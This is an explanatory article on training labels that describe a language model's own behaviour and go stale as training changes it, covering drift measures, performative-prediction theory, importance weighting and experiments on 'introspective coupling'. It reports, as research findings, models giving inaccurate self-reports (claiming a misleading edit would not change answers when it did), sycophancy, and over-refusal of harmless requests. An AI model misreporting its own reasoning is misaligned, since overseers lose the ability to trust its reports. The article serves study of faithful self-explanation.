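# Training targets that depend on the model's own behaviour and go out of date during training

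## What a policy-dependent training target is and how it goes out of date

A policy-dependent training target is a label whose correct value depends on how the model in training currently behaves. "Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning, and here it means the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given input. Developers of large language models use such labels to teach a model to explain its answers, to admit ignorance, to state how confident it is, or to write more like the better of its own drafts. They usually get the labels by running the model and recording what it does. Training then changes the model's behaviour, so a label may no longer be correct by the time the model is trained on it.

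A model might answer A to a multiple-choice question that includes the line "Hint: A", but B to the same question without the hint. A developer who wants the model to report such influences asks how its answer would change without the hint, and writes a training target saying it would change to B. This target is correct when it is written. The developer then trains the model on thousands of such pairs. Because the same weights produce the explanations and the answers, training also shifts the answers, and by the end of the run the model answers B with or without the hint. The old target is still in the dataset, where it now trains the model to report a change that no longer happens. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce its experiments with fixed explanation labels.

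The hint label goes out of date because of the training run itself. A label such as the name of a country's president can also go out of date, but only because the world has changed. The label "2 + 2 = 4" stays correct throughout training, even though training may make the model worse at arithmetic.

The label is a function L(x, π) of the input x and the policy π. For the arithmetic question, L is the same for every π. For the hint question, L depends on the most probable answers under π with and without the hint. The developer computes L(x, π₀) from a saved version of the model, the snapshot π₀, and uses that label at a later step t, when the policy is πₜ. If L(x, π₀) and L(x, πₜ) differ, the label has gone stale.

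*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form for objectives of this type. In ordinary training on examples, the dataset fixes the right output and only the model's probability for it varies. In what the paper calls self-consistency objectives, a function scores how consistent several of the model's current outputs are with each other, for instance an answer and the model's description of how it answers. The weights therefore affect both the description and the behaviour that makes it right or wrong. Computing the labels in advance leaves the effect on behaviour out of the calculation. Training then takes much less compute, but the labels go out of date as the model's behaviour changes.

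### How training moves the policy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given outputs: for each input x the dataset holds an output y, and each step adjusts the weights to raise the probability π(y | x). Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model nothing to copy. The model samples its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

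- SFT: −E[log π(y | x)], with y drawn from a fixed outside source
- RL: −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)], with y drawn from π itself

Here A(x, y) is the advantage, the reward of y normalised against the other rewards for the same x. The reward may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, as SFT, followed by training on preferences and then RL on tasks with checkable answers. Leading models go through many rounds of this, so a lot of training can follow after a label is computed from an early checkpoint.

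Data is on-policy if the current model produced it and off-policy if an older or different model, or a person, did. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) count human demonstrations, ready-made preference pairs and replayed outputs of earlier policies all as off-policy. The terms describe where the text came from, not whether the label attached to it is still true.

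The change in behaviour since the snapshot is drift, and the usual measure of it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ πₜ) = Σ π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)], summed over outputs y

The KL divergence between the old and new policies is zero when they agree and grows as the new policy assigns less probability to outputs the old one used to produce. Many RL pipelines subtract a KL term from the reward. Lambert's version puts the current policy first and the starting model second, and multiplies the penalty by a coefficient β. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began.

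However, a small drift can make a label stale when a much larger one would not. Suppose the snapshot gives A a probability of 0.55 and B 0.45 when shown the hint, and training swaps the two figures. The KL divergence is about 0.02 in natural-log units. The model now prefers B with or without the hint, so the label is false. On another question, the snapshot gives A 0.99 with the hint, and after training A falls to 0.70 while B rises to 0.30. The divergence is about 0.31, roughly fifteen times as large, but the model still prefers A and the label is still true. Whether a yes-or-no label goes stale depends on how close the model was to changing its answer when the developer took the snapshot.

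Guo and colleagues use a cruder measure that suits their labels better. Their Behavioral Match is the share of held-out questions on which the trained model and the snapshot give the same answer both with the cue and without it. A label is still true when both answers match, but it can also be true when they don't. Suppose the snapshot answers A with the cue and B without it, so the label says that the model would "change to B" if the cue were removed. If the trained model now answers C with the cue but still answers B without it, the label remains true. Behavioral Match is therefore a lower bound on the share of labels that remain correct.

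Researchers have not settled how well KL divergence predicts other changes in behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured how much it forgot on unrelated benchmarks. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting, and 96% in a toy image task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. In some cases, a larger divergence went with less forgetting.

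The training method also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy RL reached the same accuracy on a new task as SFT with much less KL drift. They attribute this to RL reweighting outputs the model already produces, while SFT pulls the model toward whatever distribution the examples have. Other things being equal, labels would probably go out of date more slowly under RL.

A developer can also limit how much of the model can change during training. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the weights and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices U and V and uses W + UV in place of W. The rank r, the inner dimension that U and V share, limits the changes UV can represent. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for full fine-tuning.

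In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour and computed most of the labels once, from the initial model, reasoning that LoRA updates are relatively small and preserve much of what the model does. Other evidence supports this only in part. Guo and colleagues tried ranks from 32 to 256 and saw behaviour drift at every one, though less than under full fine-tuning. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026), a study of a LoRA variant that works on a compressed copy of the model, found that high-rank adapters moved the model further from the original in KL divergence than full fine-tuning or low-rank adapters did. LoRA forgot least in nine of the twelve settings in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), but the paper compared it only with other lightweight methods. Drift under LoRA depends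 on both the rank and the task, so a developer has to measure it.

### Four families of target

**Facts about the model.** The hint label is of this kind. It is a causal importance label, which records whether and how the output changes when someone removes or alters part of the input. Zeng and colleagues produce such labels by sampling several completions each of the original prompt and an edited one, then comparing the most common answer to each. In one of their examples, a short misleading statement inserted into a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from the correct 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models said, when asked, that the edit would not change their answer. The correct label for both was "yes", but it would become "no" if later training made them resistant to the trick.

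Labels for what a model knows can go out of date in the same way. *R-Tuning* (2023) identified questions beyond the original model's knowledge and trained the model to decline them. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that the "I don't know" label stays in the dataset even after training has enabled the model to answer the question.

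Confidence labels depend on both the world and the model. In Pres and colleagues' formulation, the model states the probability that it will answer a question correctly, and the score compares this probability with the share of its sampled answers that are correct. That share can change during training even though the correct answers stay the same. If the snapshot used to compute the label gets a question right three times in ten, the label is 30%. If the model later gets it right seven times in ten, the old label trains it to be underconfident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) warns of this problem for targets computed from a "stale snapshot".

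**Comparisons between the model's outputs.** A judge looks at two answers from the model and picks the better one. If the judge is a person or a separate system, the policy affects which answers are compared but not the verdict on them. In some forms of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the model judges its own answers. Pres and colleagues treat this as another self-consistency objective, in which the model's evaluations of its own outputs supply the training signal. Training then changes how the model judges as well as how it answers, so the later model might reverse the earlier one's verdict on the same pair.

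A self-consistency target comes from the model's agreement with itself, either across versions of a prompt or across repeated samples. In *TTRL* (2025), the model answers an unlabelled question many times, and the majority answer becomes the label. Each output that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The method doesn't check whether the majority answer is correct, and if training changes the majority answer, the label changes too.

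**The advantage in the RL loss above estimates how much better than usual an output is.** If a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success, the average reward is 0.25 and a correct solution scores 0.75 above that. If the model later solves the problem in seven of eight attempts, the same solution scores only 0.125 above the average. Any change in the success rate makes an advantage out of date, whereas a hint label can stay the same through considerable change in the model before it flips.

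### Label staleness and sample staleness

The hint label is an example of label staleness, because it was true of the snapshot but is false of the current model. Old training data can also go out of date while every label stays true. This is called sample staleness, and it happens when the labels concern outputs that the current model rarely produces.

Suppose a model writes two summaries of a report, one accurate and one with an invented figure, and a reader marks the accurate one as better. After some training, the model writes in a different style and would no longer produce either summary. The reader's judgement is still sound, but training on it is less relevant to the mistakes the model makes now.

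A single training method can involve both kinds. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence once before reasoning and once after. The target for the first statement is the success rate over a group of attempts at the prompt, so it describes the policy and becomes false as the policy improves. The target for the second is whether one particular attempt reached the right answer. This stays true however much the model changes, though the model may stop making attempts like that one.

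Sample staleness has a measurable effect even when the data are fixed and correct. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) scored 4,134 preference pairs at steps 50, 150 and 250 of a training run by how useful each was to learn from at that step. The rank correlation between the early and late scores fell below 0.5. Some pairs had become saturated, meaning the model already favoured the better answer so firmly that it had little left to learn from them. Others had gone from unstable to usable. The preference labels had not changed, but a developer who had picked the best pairs before training would have had a poor selection by the end.

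The two kinds can overlap. *PolicyLong* (2026) studies training on long texts, where a common approach is to build the data around points where the base model is uncertain what comes next. During training, the model's uncertainty at those points shifted considerably, and the data became too easy compared with data built from the current model. The label "the model is uncertain here" had often become false, and the text, though still genuine, gave the model little to learn from.

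There are three broad remedies. Regeneration means recomputing the labels or samples with the current model, at every step, at intervals or between rounds of training. Off-policy correction keeps the old samples but reweights, clips or drops them to account for the difference between the current model and the snapshot that produced them. The third remedy is to keep the model's behaviour close to the snapshot's, for example with a KL penalty, so that the old labels stay accurate.

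Off-policy correction only fixes stale samples. If the current model gives an old answer a tenth of its former probability, a weight of 0.1 makes that answer count about as much as it would in a fresh batch, but reweighting doesn't correct a false label. Keeping the model's behaviour fixed still makes sense for the hint labels, because the developer wants to improve the explanations, not change the answers. It is of little use for confidence labels in a run meant to make the model better at mathematics. Regeneration can fix both kinds of staleness, but for a causal importance label it requires several new completions of two prompts for every question in the dataset.

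## Theory of targets that move with the model

Training on regenerated labels changes the model, so the labels can go out of date again. Researchers studying predictions about people were the first to ask whether this process ever settles down. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining stops changing such a model.

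### Repeated retraining as a search for a fixed point

In their framework, the data distribution D(θ) depends on the model's parameters θ. In each round, the developer collects data from D(θ) and trains a new model to minimize the average loss on them. When the labels describe a language model, D(θ) consists of the questions and the labels that are correct for the model with weights θ, and a round consists of regenerating the labels and then doing a full training run. A model is stable if retraining on data from its own D(θ) gives back the same model, in which case the labels it was trained on are correct for it.

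An example with a single parameter comes from Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. The model estimates the average of a quantity, and the average itself shifts with the estimate θ, to μ + εθ. Under squared error the best estimate is the average, so with μ = 1 and ε = 0.5 each round of retraining gives

θ(t+1) = 1 + 0.5 θ(t)

Starting from 0, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. A developer who collects labels only once, at θ = 0, gets a model at 1. The correct labels for that model average 1.5, so its estimate is 0.5 too low. Regeneration removes this error because a model at 2 produces labels that average 2.

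With 1.2 in place of 0.5, the estimates are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they never converge. The gap between the model and its correct labels grows from 1.2 after the first round to 1.44 after the second and 1.73 after the third, so the developer would do better to label once and stop.

For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

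εβ/γ < 1

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the data change. The strong convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss in any direction. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example above, β and γ are both 1, so the factor is ε.

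The guarantee fails if any of these assumptions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample with a linear loss, which has no curvature. Retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data depend on the model.

A stable model is also not necessarily optimal. The optimal model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, and it may achieve this partly by changing the data. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. Under squared error, the stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε).

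With 0.2 for both μ and ε, these come to 0.25 and 0.33. When X is +1, the stable model predicts heads with 75% probability, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the coin lands heads 77% of the time. Its prediction is less accurate, but makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the average loss from 0.188 to 0.183. The difference is small here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

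The stable model is probably the better goal for a developer who wants honest self-reports. Regeneration is a way to search for it, since each round of training treats the labels as fixed. Objectives that also train the behaviour being described, such as the self-consistency objectives of Pres and colleagues, are a way to search for the optimal model instead. Training on such an objective can reduce the loss by making the model easier to describe, for instance by making it ignore every hint. A developer might welcome that change in the case of hints, but should know that the objective allows it.

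#### How often to regenerate

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared two schedules for deploying updated models. Greedy deployment collects new data from the current model after every gradient step. Lazy deployment takes many steps on data from one version of the model before switching to the next. Both converge when εβ/γ is below 1, but greedy deployment slows down as this ratio approaches 1, because the effective curvature falls from γ to γ − εβ. In their experiments, greedy deployment did better when the data depended weakly on the model, and lazy deployment did better when the dependence was strong.

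Lazy deployment uses fewer deployments but more data. Ignoring constants, cutting the squared error to 0.0001 takes about 10,000 deployments and 10,000 samples under the greedy schedule. Under a lazy schedule where the number of steps per round grows with the square of the round number, it takes about 100 deployments and a million samples. This suits a bank, which has plenty of data and finds it expensive to replace a model. Someone training a language model is often in the opposite position, because switching to the latest weights is relatively easy, while each causal importance label requires several new completions.

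The direction of the feedback also matters, although the condition covers only its size. Suppose the coefficient is −1.2, so that a higher estimate lowers the correct labels. Full retraining gives estimates of 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, which swing more widely each time. Greedy steps of size η change θ by η(1 − 2.2θ), and θ settles at about 0.45 if η is small. Regenerating the labels more often therefore prevents overshooting. It doesn't help when the coefficient is +1.2, because even tiny steps then move the model away from the fixed point.

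#### Where neural networks break the assumptions

A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex in its weights, because many different weight settings give the same outputs. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. This suits the hint label, which depends on the weights only through the model's answers.

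It is also doubtful that the sensitivity condition holds. A hint label flips when the model's most probable answer changes, so a tiny change in the weights can flip it. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. No model is stable in this case, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Using many questions should make the overall jumps smaller, because only the questions close to a tie flip at any one time, but this does not guarantee that the sensitivity is low enough.

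Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the restrictions on how models influence data "patently false in practice". Without them, a single stable model may not exist. Even where one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard, or at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game. They prove that a stable mixture of models always exists if the loss is convex. The developer picks a model at random from the mixture each time, and no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Their method needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. For a LoRA adapter with 131,000 trainable parameters, that would mean well over 100,000 regenerations, so the method is of little practical use for language models.

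However, retraining can still converge when the condition is broken. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also ran a credit-scoring simulation in which loan applicants adjust their finances to the bank's model. The theorem guaranteed convergence only up to a sensitivity of about 0.01, but retraining still converged when they set it to 100. A developer can also weaken the feedback by mixing in data that don't depend on the model. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if these make up a share α of the data, the factor εβ/γ is multiplied by 1 − α. If a quarter of the data were fixed in this way, a factor of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which is low enough for convergence. The fixed data would presumably have to concern the same behaviour, since arithmetic problems are unlikely to stabilise a model's reports about hints.

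### Importance weights and their variance

The weights used in off-policy correction come from a simple identity. Suppose a developer wants the average of some quantity f(y) over the current model's outputs, but has only outputs from the snapshot. Multiplying and dividing by π₀(y | x) gives

Σ πₜ(y | x) f(y) = Σ π₀(y | x) w(y) f(y), where w(y) = πₜ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over the snapshot's outputs, each multiplied by its importance weight w. If the snapshot produced A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the current model produces each half the time, an old A has a weight of 0.625 and an old B has a weight of 2.5. In a batch of 100 old answers, the 80 As count as 50 and so do the 20 Bs. The method requires the snapshot to give some probability to everything the current model can produce. If the snapshot never produced B, there are no old Bs to reweight. Developers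 can break this requirement without noticing, because many sampling settings give unlikely words zero probability.

Variance in the weights is a problem for long answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable under the current model, the weight is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. If each is 1% less probable, the weight is about 0.00004.

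Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the variance under the simplifying assumption that the ratios at different positions are independent. With the same divergence at each of T positions, it is

Var(w) = (1 + χ²)ᵀ − 1

where χ² is the variance of the ratio for a single token. Suppose that at each token the snapshot chose evenly between two words, while the current model favours one of them by 55% to 45%. Then χ² is 0.01, and over 1,000 tokens the variance is again about 21,000. By the usual rule of thumb, which divides the number of samples by 1 + Var(w), a batch of 21,000 old answers is worth about one fresh answer. A typical old answer in this example has a weight of only about 0.007. The weights still average 1 in theory, but only because of rare answers with enormous weights, which a real batch probably won't contain.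 *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem for the long records of AI agents at work, where a few samples can dominate the whole estimate.

Two common RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, keep the variance low by weighting each token by its own ratio alone, but this introduces a bias. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that the ratio corrects the choice of the next token, while the text before it still comes from the old policy. Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying the ratios up to and including the current token. They prove that this removes the bias and has lower variance than the weight for the whole answer. In the 55-to-45 example, the variance is 1.7 at token 100 but 21,000 at token 1,000. In practice, developers also clip large ratios or drop the samples that contain them, accepting some bias in return for stability.

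### How far the policy can move before old samples mislead

A result by Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, shows exactly what token-level weights leave out. Let J(π) be the average reward of policy π. The advantage A(s, a) is how much the expected reward rises when the model adds token a to the text so far, s, assuming that the old policy writes the rest. For answers of finite length, their performance difference lemma is

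J(π′) − J(π) = the average, over answers written by π′, of Σ A(sₜ, aₜ)

For the proof, we add up the advantages along an answer. Each advantage is the expected reward after a token minus the expected reward before it, so the terms in the middle cancel and leave the final reward minus J(π). Averaging this difference over the new policy's answers gives the lemma.

The advantages come from the old policy, but they are averaged over the situations that the new policy reaches. Old data contain those situations in the wrong proportions. Suppose a model starts each mathematics problem either by estimating, which works half the time, or with algebra. The old policy chooses algebra on 10% of problems and succeeds with it 20% of the time, so it solves 47% overall. The new policy chooses algebra on 90% of problems and succeeds with it 90% of the time, so it solves 86% overall.

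The old policy was bad at algebra, so its advantages for choosing algebra are negative, and choosing it so often contributes −0.24 to the total. Doing the algebra better gains 0.70 on each problem where the model tries it. The new policy tries it on 90% of problems, so the total is 0.63 − 0.24 = 0.39, which is the true improvement. If the developer uses the old policy's rate of 10%, the total is 0.07 − 0.24 = −0.17, and a large improvement looks like a loss. Token-level weights would estimate −0.17 even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of the advantages.

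The error is small when the policy changes little. Kakade and Langford consider an update that follows a new policy with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. The estimated gain grows in proportion to α, while the error grows roughly with α², because an error requires the model to act differently now and also to have reached, by acting differently earlier, a state the old policy would not have reached.

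Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended this to any pair of policies. Let L(π′) be the estimate of the new policy's reward that uses the old policy's situations. Then

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · D, with C = 4Aλ/(1 − λ)²

Here D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation, A is the largest possible advantage, and λ is a discount factor, just below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. If the estimated gain exceeds C · D, the true reward must rise. With A = 1 and λ = 0.99, C is 39,600, so an estimated gain of 0.1 guarantees an improvement only if D is below 0.0000025. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that following this theory would mean taking very small steps. Their algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence to a chosen value, which works well in their experiments but no longer guarantees improvement.

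The bound is even weaker for language models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for an answer of T tokens. If the KL divergence is at most δ at each token, the error is at most T(T − 1)δ. With a δ of 0.0001, this limit is about 1 for an answer of 100 tokens and 1,677 for 4,096 tokens, on a task where the highest possible reward is 1. Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds that reduce 1,677 to 8.2, or to 4.1 with a second measure of divergence, but both are still too large to guarantee anything in this example.

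All of these bounds depend on the worst token in any possible context, which nobody can check for a neural network. A gradient step changes the network's behaviour in every context, including those not in the batch, and the average divergence can be low even when the divergence in a rare context is very large. The advantages are also estimates. Li and colleagues add that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, so even new samples are a little off-policy. These bounds are worst-case limits, however, so a bound of 1,677 means only that the theory can't rule out failure. Developers have to find out by experiment how much staleness a run can tolerate.

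#### Weights can amplify a false label

Reweighting doesn't correct a false label, and it can increase the label's influence. Suppose a developer rewards the model for reports that match stored labels, and one label says that the answer would "change to B" without the hint. The current model no longer follows the hint, so the label is now false. The snapshot gave this report a probability of 0.3, but training has raised it to 0.9. The report's weight is the ratio of the two, which is 3, so reweighting triples the update toward a false statement. Because weights are never negative, reweighting can make that update larger or smaller but can't reverse it.

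Old advantages are less of a problem than old hint labels. If the stored average reward for a question is 0.25 and the current average is 0.875, every advantage for that question is too high by 0.625. Because this error is the same for every answer to the question, it makes the update noisier but doesn't change the expected update, provided that the weights are correct. However, a constant shift can't correct a stored value that depends on how the old policy would have finished an answer.

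### Stale labels as label noise

If a developer neither regenerates the labels nor keeps the model's behaviour fixed, some of the labels will be false. How much this matters depends on which examples have false labels. The derivation here is original, but its setting comes from research on classifiers trained with wrong labels.

Suppose there are K possible labels, and a share a of the stored labels still agrees with the current model. Suppose also that the errors are random and spread evenly, so that each wrong label appears with frequency (1 − a)/(K − 1). A model trained on these data learns the frequencies, and its most probable output is the most common label. The right label is the most common one as long as

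a > (1 − a)/(K − 1), which simplifies to a > 1/K

With four possible labels and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, the model still learns the right answer as long as agreement stays above 25%. At 40% agreement, the right label has a frequency of 0.4 and each wrong one 0.2. With agreement a and K labels, the right label's lead over each wrong one shrinks from 1 to (aK − 1)/(K − 1), which is 0.2 here, so the model needs more data to pick it out. Stale labels of this kind slow learning but do not change which answer the model learns. However, they distort the model's probabilities. A model that should be sure of its report will give it a probability of only 0.4, which is an error if the developer wanted to train confidence.

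Now suppose the errors all fall on one kind of input. In a dataset of yes-or-no labels for whether a hint affects the model's answer, 10% of the questions are about history. The snapshot followed the hint on 60% of the history questions, in no pattern the network can detect, and the current model never does. The labels on the other questions are all still correct, so only 6% of the labels are false overall, but most of the history labels are. The model learns to say that hints affect its answers to history questions, and is wrong about all of them. If the same number of errors were scattered evenly across the dataset, it would be right about every question.

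If the affected inputs make up a share q of the dataset and their labels all err in the same direction, an overall error rate just above q/2 is enough to teach the model the wrong label on all of them. The overall agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a set of stale labels is safe. A developer would need to measure agreement separately for each kind of question.

Experiments with image classifiers support the first half of this derivation. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11% of the labels were then right, against the 10% expected from chance, but a network still recognised over 90% of digits. Noisier labels required far more data. Reaching 90% took about 2,000 correct labels with ten noisy labels for each, and about 10,000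 with fifty. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that, as the amount of data grows without limit, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy whenever the rate of evenly spread errors is below (K − 1)/K, which is equivalent to agreement above 1/K.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) give the closest support for the second half in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. They trained small networks on artificial data with up to ten classes. When all the errors in a class went to one particular wrong label, accuracy collapsed at an error rate of 50%, however many classes there were. When the errors depended on the input, the worst pattern put them far from the boundary between classes, on inputs whose correct label should have been obvious, and significantly reduced accuracy at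 error rates of only 10% and 20%. The history example is closer to this pattern. Errors from slight drift probably do less damage, because the first labels to go out of date are those where the snapshot was nearly undecided.

Stale labels also differ from ordinary noise in that their errors aren't random. Each label was correct for the snapshot, so a network that can work out from the question how the snapshot behaved can learn to describe the snapshot accurately. The errors then never average out, however much data there is, and the model's reports are wrong exactly where its behaviour has changed since the snapshot. The limit of 1/K is therefore a best case.

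Research on noisy labels also assumes that the correct labels stay fixed during training. In a run with stale labels, the share of wrong labels starts near zero and rises as the model drifts. Training on the same dataset can produce accurate reports in the first few hundred steps and false ones later, so whether the final model reports accurately depends partly on when the developer stops training.

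## Experiments with fixed explanation labels and a changing model

Guo and colleagues found that a model trained on fixed labels about its own behaviour ends up describing its current behaviour, rather than that of the earlier snapshot, if a penalty limits how far the behaviour drifts. They call this effect introspective coupling. It seems surprising because none of the labels mentions the new behaviour.

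### Earlier work on self-explanation

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicting itself was right 48.5% of the time, while another model trained on the same record of behaviour was right 31.8% of the time. The researchers then changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%, an early sign that self-descriptions can follow a change in behaviour. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

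*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced the hint task used in the later experiments. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was trained to explain how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. It gave exactly the right explanation 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same labels about Qwen and 8.9% for Qwen without training. The paper treats the explained model as a fixed target, so the 83.4% measures how accurately the trained Qwen describes the untrained one. It does not show whether the trained Qwen also describes itself accurately.

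Belinda Li wrote in the essay *Introspective Interpretability* that an alternative to regenerating the labels is to train on the original ones "and hope behavior doesn't shift too dramatically". Guo and colleagues tested this approach.

### How the experiments work

The main experiments fully fine-tune a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of three tasks. The hint task uses 14,042 exam questions, and the cue is an added line such as "Hint: A". The moral-judgement task uses 24,966 Reddit stories. The model decides whether the writer of each story was in the wrong, and the cue is a system prompt that frames the story. In the refusal task, the cue is a system prompt about the user's role, for example that the user is a certified sex-education teacher. A second language model classifies each free-form response as a refusal or not. The refusal training set has 14,624 harmless requests that models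 tend to refuse and 8,812 harmful ones.

Guo and colleagues label each input by running the starting model with and without the cue, then train the model to minimise

L(π) = E[−log π(e | q)] + λ E[KL(π₀(y | x) ‖ π(y | x))]

In the first term, q is the question about the cue and e is the stored explanation. The second term is a KL penalty that keeps the model's ordinary answers y to the task inputs x close to those of the starting model π₀. The weight λ is 1 in the main experiments and 0 in the comparison runs without a penalty. The labels come from π₀ throughout.

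After training, the model explains its answers on held-out inputs, and the explanations receive two scores. The Orig score is the share that exactly match the starting model's labels. The Self score is the share that exactly match new labels, which Guo and colleagues build from the trained model's answers with and without the cue. A model that had only memorised how the starting model behaves would score higher on Orig than on Self. Introspective coupling means that Self is higher than Orig.

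### Results with and without the penalty

With the penalty, Self was higher than Orig on all three tasks. On the hint task, Self was 88% and Orig was 78.5%. The two scores can differ only on inputs where the old and new labels disagree. On those inputs, the explanation matched the model's current behaviour 79% of the time for the hint task, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

The model's explanations were less reliable on questions where its behaviour had changed. The gap of 9.5 points implies that the old and new labels disagreed on roughly 15% of the held-out hint questions. For the overall Self score to be 88%, the explanations must have been right about 90% of the time where the label had stayed the same and 79% where it had changed. In the refusal task, more than a third of the explanations were wrong where the behaviour had changed.

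Without the penalty, the order reversed and the explanations fitted the starting model better. The model's behaviour also drifted much further. During training on the hint task, the share of questions on which its pair of answers matched the snapshot's settled at about 86% with the penalty and fell to about 54% without it. Most of the fall came within the first 1,000 steps, and almost all of it was in the answers to questions with the hint. This may be a side effect of the task, because the explanation prompt contains the question and the hint, and the correct explanation ends with the answer the model would give without the hint. Training on thousands of these examples could teach the model to ignore hints when it answers normally as well.

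A high Self score could simply mean that the trained model's behaviour had become easier to describe. If it had stopped following hints altogether, for example, every correct explanation would start with "would not change". Guo and colleagues checked this in two ways. They scored the "would change" and "would not change" cases separately, using a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and both scores were above 88%. They also trained a fresh copy of the starting model on labels from the trained model. It matched those labels 78.5% of the time, the same as the first model's score on the original labels, so the new labels were no easier to learn. This second model drifted too, and its explanations again fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted its training labels.

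The result also held on the hint task for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-8B could not already do any of the tasks. It scored between 14% and 18% when given only a few worked examples in the prompt.

Coupling probably occurs because the model can get the training labels right in two ways. It can learn which questions the snapshot changed its answer to, or it can work out what it would answer without the hint, using the same computation that produces its normal answers, and report the result. The second method keeps explanations up to date because any change to the answers also changes the reports. While the model's behaviour stays close to the snapshot's, this method matches nearly all the stored labels, so training reinforces it. As the behaviour drifts, training penalises the method on more and more questions.

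#### Signs of a shared computation

Guo and colleagues looked for this shared computation with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. They paired questions that had the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of them. They copied the activations at a single layer and token from one question's run into the other's, and measured how far this moved the answer and the explanation, each on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch).

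If the two outputs rely on the same computation, patches that change the answer should also change the explanation. Across layers and tokens, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the one trained without it and 0.20 in the starting model. The starting model's figure means little because that model could hardly explain its answers. Comparing the two trained models is more informative, since both had learned to produce explanations and the coupling was stronger in the one trained with the penalty.

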